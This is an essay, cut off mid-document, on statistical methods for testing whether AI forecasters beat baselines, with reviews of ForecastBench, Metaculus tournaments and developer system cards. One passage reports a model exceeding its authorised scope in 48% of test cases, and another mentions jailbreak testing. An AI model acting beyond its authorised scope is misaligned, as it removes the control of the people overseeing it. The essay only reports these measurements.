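A margin that suits one set of questions can be too wide for another. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, scored forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Single games are hard to predict, and the betting odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.007 to 0.011. With a margin of 0.01, the constant forecast would come close to counting as equivalent to the betting odds.

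The odds also beat the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a statistics website, by 0.0006 to 0.0027. A lead this small would have been undetectable with fewer games. It is well below the 0.01 that the invented developer chose, but it is nearly a fifth of the odds' lead over the coin. Whether it matters depends on how someone uses the forecasts. For example, it could be worth money to a person who bets on every game, but it wouldn't help a fan decide which one to watch.

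The size of an edge in the average score can also be a poor guide to how much it affects decisions. Suppose a baseline gives a group of events a probability of 0.62, the model gives 0.70, and the true probability is 0.70. The model's edge is 0.0064, but it changes nothing for a user who acts whenever the probability exceeds 50%. Now suppose the baseline gives 0.12, the model gives 0.08, and the true probability is 0.08. The edge is only 0.0016, but it is worth more to a user for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That user should act above 10%, so the model reverses every decision about these events. Acting on an event with a probability of 0.08 produces 0.92 false alarms on average, while ignoring it does as much harm on average as 0.72 false alarms.

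### The best of twenty models

Suppose a developer tests 20 models, none of them better than the baseline, and counts a lead as significant if its one-sided p-value is below 2.5%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one model appears significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If each model's measured lead has a standard error of 0.008, the best of the 20 would lead the baseline by about 0.015 on average.

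White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares such searches to a newsletter scam. The scammer tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If the list starts with 10,240 people, ten will receive ten correct predictions in a row and might pay for the eleventh.

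The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of models. With 20 models, each would need a one-sided p-value below 0.00125, or a lead of about 3.0 standard errors. The invented model's lead of 2.5 would not be enough, even if the questions were independent. The correction is valid however the models are related, but it is too strict when they are similar, because 20 nearly identical versions of one model are only slightly more likely to produce a false positive than a single version.

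White's reality check accounts for the resemblance. Its null hypothesis is that no model has an advantage over the baseline. The analyst calculates each model's mean lead, then resamples the questions thousands of times, using the same draw for every model. In each draw, the analyst subtracts each model's observed mean lead from its mean lead in the draw, which simulates the null hypothesis, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of draws in which that difference is at least as large as the largest observed lead. As with other bootstraps, the analyst can resample blocks or whole clusters when the forecasts are linked.

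This test only works if the developer keeps the forecasts of every model tried, including the abandoned ones, so a buyer who sees only the best model's forecasts can't run it.

Including one very poor model can inflate the reality check's p-value. A forecaster who gives 0.90 to all 400 invented questions trails the baseline by 0.36, or 13 standard errors. But that forecaster's score differences vary so widely that, after the analyst removes this deficit, its lead exceeds 0.020 in about 23% of draws. Adding this forecaster to the comparison would therefore raise the p-value for the invented model's lead to at least 0.23.

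Peter Hansen published a refinement in 2005 that largely solves this problem. It divides each model's lead by that lead's standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate, and it stops treating models that are clearly worse than the baseline as equal to it. In *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, Clark and McCracken (2010) say these changes make the test more accurate and more powerful. They also warn that both versions can fail when every rival is the baseline equation with extra variables added, because nearly identical forecasts make these tests unreliable, as they do the Diebold-Mariano test. A similar problem might arise with twenty language models that each make small adjustments to the market price. Clark and McCracken solve it for equations by generating artificial data in which the baseline is correct and refitting every equation to those data, but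 an outsider can't refit a commercial language model.

If there is no natural baseline, the developer can ask which models might be the best. In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) start with all the models and test whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, they drop the worst performer and repeat the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. With enough data, the surviving set includes the best model at least 95% of the time. When the data are uninformative, most models survive. Survival doesn't show that the models are equally good, because each round is an ordinary significance test without a margin.

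Hansen and colleagues included two versions of "no change" in their comparison of inflation forecasts. A forecast that repeated last month's inflation rate was never in the final set. But in the later, calmer part of the data, a forecast that repeated the past year's rate had the lowest squared error. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether economic models could beat a no-change forecast, and Hansen and colleagues trace the disagreement to these two definitions.

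A joint test can also check whether a group of forecasters is equally accurate. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017) developed one in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods* that avoids the loss of power from correcting many pairwise tests. A rejection shows that at least one forecaster's accuracy differs from the others', but not which one. The test becomes unreliable when there are many forecasters and few observations. With 20 forecasters, the test requires estimating 190 variances and covariances, far too many for 50 clusters.

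Free software exists for most of these corrections, so developers have little reason to skip them. The *Module Reference* for the arch package documents code for the tests by White and Hansen, the model confidence set, and a stepwise test that identifies every model that beats the baseline.

### Looking at the results early

Testing one model repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests the model's lead over the baseline after every 80 questions, up to five times in all, and announces success as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If the model is no better or worse than the baseline, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is practically certain eventually.

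Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated repeated testing of two equally good forecasters over 600 forecasts. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level, run after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts as well as at the end, found a false difference 12% of the time. They suspect that early stopping is common. It can even happen unplanned, when researchers try a method on a small part of the data and continue only if the results look promising.

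If the developer knows the number of looks in advance, a stricter threshold at each look can keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. For five evenly spaced looks, the threshold is a p-value of about 0.016. But live leaderboards have no final look, and developers often want to stop whenever the answer seems clear. In these cases, they need a method that remains valid at every look, however many there are.

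### Betting against the baseline

Henzi and Ziegel use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. An e-value can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

Take the earlier question to which the baseline gives 0.30 and the model gives 0.60. The model has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is above the midpoint, 0.45. The gambler bets that it is, at odds that would be fair if the probability were exactly 0.45. The size of the bet depends on a working guess at the true probability. In their study of rain forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel put this guess three quarters of the way from the defending forecast to the challenger's, which here gives 0.525. The e-value is then

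0.525/0.45 ≈ 1.17 if the event happens, and 0.475/0.55 ≈ 0.86 if it doesn't.

A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each question in turn ends up with the product of the e-values. If the baseline is at least as good as the model on every question, no bet favours the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every question, stop as soon as the product reaches 20, and still keep the false alarm rate to at most 5%. The inverse of an e-value works as a cautious p-value, so 20 corresponds to 0.05.

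A bad working guess lowers the test's power because the money grows more slowly, but it can't cause extra false alarms as long as the gambler makes the guess before seeing the outcome. The method also doesn't require a large sample or a pattern that is stable over time.

This betting test has less power than an ordinary one-sided test with a fixed sample. If the true probability is 0.60 on every question like this one, the gambler's money grows by about 3.4% per question and typically takes around 90 questions to reach $20. The fixed-sample test would have 80% power with 66 questions.

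Henzi and Ziegel tried the method on about five years of rain forecasts for the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. They compared three ways of statistically correcting a weather model's output. For most comparisons, e-values and Diebold-Mariano tests led to the same conclusion. In one comparison of next-day forecasts, the e-value passed 10 after 9% of the data at one airport and after 85% of the data in Zurich.

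In Brussels, the simpler and fuller versions of one method differed in average Brier score by only 0.001. The Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.07, but the e-value was above 100, which counts as decisive evidence. Henzi and Ziegel attribute this disagreement to their stronger null hypothesis, under which the simpler version is at least as good every day. Rejecting it shows that the fuller version was sometimes better, but not that it was better on average.

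Choe and Ramdas consider this a serious limitation when the two forecasters are unrelated. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better every seventh day and much worse on all other days. A powerful test of the every-day hypothesis would eventually reject it in favour of the forecaster who is usually worse.

### Confidence sequences

Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average lead over all the forecasts so far. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that starts at the first forecast and is updated after each new one. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true average lead at that point. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single point chosen in advance.

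After each outcome, the analyst updates the mean score difference and adds to a running total the squared gap between the new difference and the average of the earlier ones. This total measures how much the differences vary. A formula converts it into an interval wide enough that random drift is unlikely ever to carry the mean outside. The analyst can stop whenever the interval excludes zero. An equivalent method tracks two bets, one against each forecaster, and stops when either has multiplied its stake by 40. The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because the 5% false alarm rate is split between the two bets.

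The method assumes that both forecasts come before the outcome and that the score differences have known limits, as they do with the Brier score. It allows the forecasters' relative skill to change in any way over time. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so it needs a modified version of the method.

Using the measured variation makes a confidence sequence much narrower. For the 400 invented questions, a version that uses only the limits of −1 and 1 gives the lead of 0.020 a margin of error of about 0.15. An approximate version that uses the observed standard deviation, tuned to be narrowest at 400 questions, gives about 0.024, or an interval from −0.004 to 0.044. The ordinary interval for independent questions runs from 0.004 to 0.036, and the approximate version would need about 2.4 times as many questions to be that narrow. Choe and Ramdas's main method gives a wider interval than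 the approximate version in a sample of this size, because it allows for extreme differences that the sample may have missed by chance.

In the baseball data, the interval stayed on the side favoring the betting odds after roughly 10,000 games. By the last game, the e-value against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good as the odds on average was 2,979. Checking the score after every game for ten years would not make this result less trustworthy than checking it once.

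Choe and Ramdas also reanalysed the next-day rain forecasts. In Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel had found strong evidence that one method was sometimes better than another, but the confidence sequence showed no significant difference on average. In Brussels, the same method had a clear average lead by 2012, lost it late that year, and regained it only in 2016. A developer who stopped testing in 2012 could truthfully have claimed that the method had done better up to then, but that result would have been a poor guide to the next three years.

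The guarantee applies only to past forecasts. Choe and Ramdas point out that no method can show which forecaster will do better next without assumptions about how the future resembles the past. A buyer who plans to use the model on new questions still has to judge whether those questions resemble the ones it was tested on.

### Linked and late questions

Multiplying e-values works when each bet is fair given everything that earlier outcomes revealed. Eight questions about one election that resolve on the same night break this rule. If all eight resolve yes and each has an e-value of about 1.17, the product is about 3.4, although the gambler has in effect won only one bet. The average of several e-values is a valid e-value even if the questions are closely linked, so the developer can average within each election, which gives about 1.17 for that night, and multiply the averages across independent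 elections.

For a confidence sequence, the developer can likewise treat each cluster as a single observation. This widens the approximate interval for the lead in the invented example to between −0.020 and 0.060. The developer could no longer even rule out that the model is materially worse than the baseline.

Forecasts that take a long time to resolve cause a different problem, because the forecaster makes new ones before learning the outcomes of the old ones. For daily forecasts made three days ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split the record into three series, each containing every third day, so that each outcome is known before the next forecast in the same series. They multiply the e-values within each series and average the three products, each of which uses only a third of the data. Stopping early also becomes harder because some bets are still open, and the developer can stop only if the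 average would still be at least 20 if all of them lost.

The loss of power can be severe. For rain forecasts in Frankfurt four days ahead, the Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0001 in favour of the fuller version of one method, while the e-value was only 5.5, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.18. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a powerful method for late outcomes, with a matching confidence sequence, as an unsolved problem.

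Questions with deadlines add a bias that none of these methods removes. Many such questions, like the earlier one about civil war in Sudan, can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A developer who updates the score whenever a question resolves will therefore see mostly yes answers at first, which makes any model that gives higher probabilities than the baseline look better than it is. To avoid this, the developer can add each question to the running score on its deadline, even if the answer was known earlier.

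That removes most of the benefit of checking early. In the invented test, the model makes all its forecasts around March and every deadline falls by the end of June, so continuous monitoring could save a few weeks at most. A single test on a date fixed in advance would be more powerful and much easier to explain.

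## What tests of AI forecasters have found

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% in a live tournament. The best AI systems of 2026 beat that baseline comfortably, so the useful comparisons are now with market prices, simple rules based on those prices, and expert human forecasters.

### Against a rule with no language model

ForecastBench asks two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting sites, where each already has a price or a crowd forecast. Dataset questions mostly ask whether a published figure, such as a share price or a temperature, will be higher on a later date. The rule in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used market prices for the first kind and base rates for the second, and only the agent built by the paper's author, Kevin Murphy, beat it significantly overall. The breakdown for three of the four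 agents, in points on ForecastBench's index, shows where the leads came from:

| Lead over the rule | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent (both rounds) | +2.3 | +4.5 (significant) | +3.4 (significant) |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 (first round only) | −1.9 | +4.7 (significant) | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B (second round only) | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

The fourth agent, from Cassi AI, finished about 0.9 points above the rule overall, which was not significant.

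On market questions, Murphy's agent beat the rule by about 0.008 in Brier score, and all of that lead came from the second round. The rule used prices about ten days old, while the agent could look up newer ones for questions from Polymarket and Manifold. In Dominus's larger comparison, using prices ten days newer improved the Brier score by 0.0076, so newer prices could account for the agent's whole lead. Murphy thinks the price histories added little beyond web search, but a fair test would give the rule the newer prices too.

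The agent's lead on dataset questions is much clearer, but part of it doesn't come from a language model. A fifth of these questions are about whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date. For these, the agent bypasses its language model and counts how often past temperatures at that time of year exceeded the current one, a calculation that a stronger baseline would also have used. The agent scored 60.8 on these questions, against 51.0 for Cassi's system. Converted to Brier scores, that gap accounts for roughly 70% of the agent's lead over Cassi's system on all dataset questions.

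The rule also did poorly on questions about share prices. It gave each one a probability of 0.58, but only about a third turned out yes. Always answering 50% would have beaten the rule on these questions, and would have done slightly better than the agent, whose index was 49.6.

The p-values are also probably too small, because Murphy resampled the test's 791 outcomes as if they were independent. These outcomes came from 400 questions, since most dataset questions had outcomes after 7, 30 and 90 days. The 119 temperature outcomes depend on the weather on only eight days, two at the start and six later, and readings at different stations have an average correlation of 0.93.

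The two rounds started two weeks apart, on 26 October and 9 November 2025, but their base rates differed a lot. The proportion of yes answers rose from 20% to 45% among the 20 share-price questions in each round, and fell from 25% to zero among the 20 on armed conflict. Because base rates can change this much in two weeks, 400 questions from two dates are much weaker evidence than 400 spread over a year. When Murphy later ran the agent on every eligible question from 14 start dates, its index was about three points lower than in the two test rounds, mostly because the market questions in the test rounds were easier.

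The agent also had some advantages over its rivals. It forecast in a backtest, while the outside systems had submitted their forecasts live. A second language model checked the search results from the first round and flagged later information in only 1.5% of those the agent had seen. But 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web had at least one flagged result.

Murphy also recalibrated the agent's forecasts on the test questions, using cross-validation, which fits the correction on some questions and applies it to others. This prevents a question's own outcome from affecting its forecast, but the outcomes of linked questions can still affect it. For example, if nearly every French station was warmer a week after the first start date, a correction fitted to most of the stations would improve the forecasts for the rest. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibration,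 so this effect is probably small.

Murphy also measured why scores varied, using 12 versions of the agent with five runs per question. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation and differences between versions for only 2.7%. Most of the rest came from particular versions doing better on particular questions, and from variation between runs. So if two forecasters answer different questions, the gap between their raw scores may be due more to the questions than to the forecasters.

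### What copying the price earns

ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question. It estimates the difficulty of a dataset question from how well all the forecasters did on it. For a market question on the main leaderboard, it uses the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, according to Dominus, who worked through the benchmark's code. The adjusted score on market questions therefore measures how far a forecaster beat or trailed the market.

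Let *D* be the forecaster's mean score difference against that price, positive when the forecaster did better, and *C* the average Brier score of the price over the whole pool of market questions. The published index is then

100 × (1 − √(*C* − *D*)).

In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769, which gave these results on market questions:

| Forecast | Score difference against the market | Index |
|---|---|---|
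| Cassi's system of May 2026 | +0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | +0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Older market price shown to forecasters | −0.0076 | 70.9 |

A program that repeated the price given in its prompt would get the last of these scores, which Dominus calls the copier line. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that.

The index can also change even when the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market stayed at 0.0173. The whole drop came from a 37% rise in *C* as harder questions entered the pool. The score difference is therefore better than the index for comparing April and August results.

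Dominus then tested all 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market price. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, two had a clear lead over the market. Cassi led by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). If none of the 90 or so forecasters who weren't clearly worse than the market had an edge, about two would still show a lead this clear by chance.

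Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which was chosen from many entries because it topped the leaderboard on largely the same questions.

High agreement with the market doesn't prove copying. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market. An entry with web tools may also have found the current price on its own.

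An AI system that beats market prices should be able to make money from them, and some developers say theirs does. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the prices were fair and the founder added no money, any betting strategy would have had at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, by the same reasoning that makes e-values work. That would be overwhelming evidence against fair prices if the account had been picked in advance, but the founder told the story at a prediction-market conference, which big winners are more likely to attend than people who lost their money. A trader can also profit without better probabilities, by reacting to news faster than others or by earning the gap between buying and selling prices.

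### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. It based this on several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from them. It reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system.

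None of these rejects equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because the announcement gives no margin for an equivalence test. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than they fit an AI lead, and it lists the comparison's weaknesses.

The biggest weakness is the human data. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Those 57 questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, and their 521 results on dataset questions count for the other half. In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters' market index was 80.3, with a 95% interval of 76.3 to 85.8. Testing AI systems on more questions can't narrow that interval, so an AI system could be several points behind the superforecasters and still count as indistinguishable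 from them.

The current AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison isn't paired and depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. That adjustment may be flawed because forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who got more of those would look better than they should. Dominus checked this for the superforecasters' market questions and found that correcting for it would increase their lead over the market by only 0.0006, but this check covers only the market half of the score. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

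The institute puts more weight on market questions because they often need judgement about events with no close precedent. On dataset questions, where looking up figures and base rates helps a lot, 17 submissions already ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment replied that the two types of question aren't so clearly separate. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help answer.

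Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 exercise left out much of what makes its forecasters good. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but in the exercise they worked largely alone and hardly updated. This objection matters to a buyer choosing between an AI system and a team of experts. It doesn't refute a narrower claim about individuals forecasting once, and an AI system could also update its forecasts every day.

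As better evidence, Good Judgment points to a Financial Times backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. On a single decision, that difference improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Fed makes only about eight decisions a year. The example shows how an AI system can match the market by following it, but it includes far too few decisions to rank forecasters.

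The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment expects a similar exercise to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions chosen by decision-makers. Even a single new round would help a great deal if the AI systems and the humans answered the same questions on the same day.

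### Experts and bots on the same questions

*FutureEval* describes how Metaculus tests forecasting bots in live seasonal tournaments. Developers enter the bots, and professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus, known as Pros, answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of Pros by combining each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. This is a good design because luck on the questions both teams answered can't help a bot get onto the team.

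The score is a logarithmic one. For a yes/no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened divided by the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and a score of −1 means about 1% lower. The first five rows below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

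| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate worked out from the two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

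The Pros won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four seasons. The bots improved by nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That is about four standard errors, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck in which questions were asked. The two sides also became more alike. On about the same number of questions, the spread of the differences between their scores was less than half as large in spring 2026 as in the earlier season.

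The summer result is closest to zero, but it is weaker evidence of a tie than the spring result because its interval is wider. Suppose Metaculus had fixed a margin of 5 points in advance, meaning that users wouldn't care about a 5% difference in the probability given to the right answer. The spring result would have just barely shown equivalence, and the summer result would not have. Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about 1.0 point, with an interval from about −2 to 4. A large lead for either side looks unlikely, but a small one is entirely possible.

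Metaculus reports that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, although many of the bots' wins were larger. A sign test on that percentage would give a p-value below 0.01 in the Pros' favour, while the test on average scores gives no significant difference. An analyst could therefore claim either a human win or a draw, depending on which of these standard tests they chose.

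These results are for a team of the ten best bots and don't carry over to whatever model a buyer uses. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, according to Wilson. The Pros also did better individually, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. These rankings use total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. In the spring table from Metaculus, one bot had the fifth-best average among the top 20 but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

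In May 2026, before either of these results, Metaculus reviewed 11 of its own analyses in *AI forecasting in 2026* and found that the Pros had beaten the bots in every comparison. The Pros also led in the two later seasons, but neither lead was significant. Good Judgment's reply in July cited the Pros' "large margin" over AI systems, which was accurate for the 2024–25 seasons but out of date by September.

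The review also ranks AI systems in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. In spring 2026, a bot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a standard prompt came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. That field included about a thousand people who answered only a few questions. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also came 33rd, in the bottom half.

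More specialised bots have since done much better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. The standings were provisional, and a ranking by points doesn't include a margin of error, so they support the tournament results but add little precision.

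### Weak baselines, market prices and experts

It is now well established that the best models beat a weak baseline. The Claude models tested by Li and colleagues, and the model that Turtel and colleagues trained with the Brier score, all beat a base-rate forecast by more than the invented developer's 0.020. Weaker models, and some good ones without search results, still lose to a constant forecast.

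Market prices are much harder to beat. Most entries on ForecastBench score worse than the market price, and Cassi's lead of 0.022 is the largest among hundreds of entries. The evidence is stronger for combining a model's forecasts with the market price, as Tiwari and colleagues tested.

The best AI systems clearly lost to experts in mid-2025, but a year later the gap was too small to detect. The Metaculus results are the stronger evidence for this, because the experts and AI systems answered the same questions live. The ForecastBench results also suggest it, but they rely on an older and smaller human sample.

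The results for markets and experts are hard to reconcile. On ForecastBench, superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017, so an AI system that matched them should beat it by about as much. Yet Cassi's is the only AI system that clearly beats the price, even before correcting for the number of systems tested. The most likely explanation is that the superforecasters forecast only 57 market questions, all on one day in 2024, too few to show how far they beat the market or which AI systems match them.

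## Whether developers should have to report a baseline comparison

A hospital or bank choosing an AI model can rarely run a live test lasting several months, so it relies mainly on what the developer publishes. Large developers publish very little about their models' probabilities. Small forecasting firms publish more, but usually not enough for a reader to repeat the firm's tests.

### What developers publish now

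xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives some of the few calibration figures from a large developer. (A system card or model card is the technical report that accompanies a new model.) xAI asked its models expert-level questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam and had them state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. It calculated the calibration error with ten bins, using the root mean square of the gaps instead of their average. The error was 0.58 for the older Grok 4, 0.19 for Grok 4.20 and 0.26 for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode.

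xAI didn't report a baseline comparison, but readers can work one out from these figures. The average squared gap within a bin is never smaller than the square of the average gap, so a model's Brier score can't be lower than the square of this calibration error. Grok 4's Brier score was therefore at least 0.58², or about 0.34. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so users would have done better to ignore the confidence Grok 4 stated on these questions.

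For Grok 4.20, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.04, which doesn't show whether the new model beats a baseline. Suppose two models each answer 40% of the questions correctly. One states 59% confidence every time. The other states 81% whenever it is right and 19% whenever it is wrong. Both have a calibration error of 0.19, but their Brier scores are 0.276 and 0.036. A constant forecast equal to their accuracy would score 0.240, so the first model does worse than this baseline and the second does much better.

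xAI compares Grok 4.20's calibration only with Grok 4's. It gives no confidence interval and doesn't discuss links between questions. Yet for other abilities it does give a human baseline. On a test of biology knowledge that could help someone make weapons, for example, Grok 4.20 scored 91% and the human baseline was 61%. Adding the model's accuracy and mean Brier score to the calibration result would have taken one line and shown whether its confidence beat a constant.

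Four months later, xAI dropped the measure. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no results on calibration or forecasting, and no confidence intervals even for small tests. On 29 internal tasks in AI development, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 57.1%, a difference of little more than one task. The coding company Cursor, which helped train Grok 4.7, describes that model in *Introducing Grok 4.7* as "better at verifying its own work", but the announcement's benchmark table has no measure of how well the model checks itself.

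Developers sometimes offer a single forecast as evidence of a model's skill, but one forecast can't show skill, whatever the outcome. When xAI launched Grok 4, for example, it showed the model giving the Los Angeles Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's World Series, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic also use the words "confidence" and "calibration" for things other than probability estimates. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks with "greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The evidence it gives alongside this claim is a test of whether the model stays within its authorised scope. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That result is useful, but it isn't about probabilities. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5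 has better "timing and calibration" in how it engages with potentially harmful requests.

OpenAI uses the statistical methods needed for a baseline comparison. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The card also reports that one apparent decline, on hateful requests that include images, is not statistically significant.

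Specialised forecasting firms come closer to a proper comparison. In its *Foresight v4* announcement, Lightning Rod names its baseline, a naive base-rate guess. It gave every model the same questions and background material, removed duplicate questions, and kept only questions about "high-impact events". A reader would need to know who decided which events were high-impact, and whether they already knew the outcomes. Removing duplicates also doesn't remove linked questions. One sample question asks whether the Strait of Hormuz would average between 40 and 50 ship transits a day, and any questions about other ranges would be linked to it.

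The table compares these two claims with the final test in the study of electricity price spikes by Lin and colleagues:

| | Claim | Compared with | 95% interval | Linked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Calibration error of 0.19 | The previous model, at 0.58 | None | Not discussed |
| Lightning Rod, Foresight V4 | Brier score 25.9% better | A naive base-rate guess | None | Duplicates removed |
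| Lin and colleagues | Brier score 0.37% better, "inconclusive" | The same program without the language model | 9.74% worse to 1.39% better | Resampled in three-day blocks |

The weakest claim in the table has the most complete evidence, but a buyer who looked only at the headline figures would probably pick one of the other two.

### Existing rules and guidance

Existing rules for AI developers mostly concern risks other than poor probability estimates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits developers who sign it to rigorously test their most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It largely doesn't cover claims that a model gives good probabilities. In the United States, NIST's 2026 report explains how to calculate uncertainty in AI tests, but NIST is not a regulator and its guidance is voluntary.

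Advertising law is more relevant, because the US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they advertise it. A developer that advertises "better probability estimates" is arguably making such a claim. But the standard doesn't specify what counts as a reasonable basis, so a developer could point to a calibration chart or an average score on a few hundred questions. A reporting rule could specify what evidence counts.

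### What other fields expect

Weather forecasters customarily report skill against a reference forecast, usually the average for the time of year or a forecast of no change.

Epidemiologists adopted a similar practice during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams. Its organisers added a baseline whose central forecast repeated the latest week's figure, and reported each team's error relative to the baseline's.

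In the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, the organisers also scored every entry relative to a no-change forecast adjusted for the seasons, using 100,000 series of business, economic and other data. Only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat this baseline. Without the comparison, the average errors of the other five could have looked respectable.

Medicine usually uses checklists to set out what studies should report. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends reporting a model's performance with confidence intervals but sets no minimum performance. Researchers also often compare such a model with two simple policies, treating every patient and treating none. Reviews have repeatedly found published studies that omit items from such checklists, so editors or regulators need to enforce them.

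Electricity price forecasting shows what can happen when a field has no established custom of comparing forecasts with a baseline. Lin and colleagues cite a review that found many new methods were tested on private data and short periods, against weak benchmarks, and without checking whether the results could be due to chance. They also list five earlier studies that added text processed by a language model to price forecasts. Only one tested whether the text improved the forecasts. Its result was not statistically significant over all periods, only over those when the price turned out to be high. Selecting periods by outcome in this way produces the forecaster's dilemma.

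Unlike a checklist, the epidemic hub and the M4 competition prevented teams from picking a weak baseline, because the organisers chose one for everyone.

### The case for a requirement

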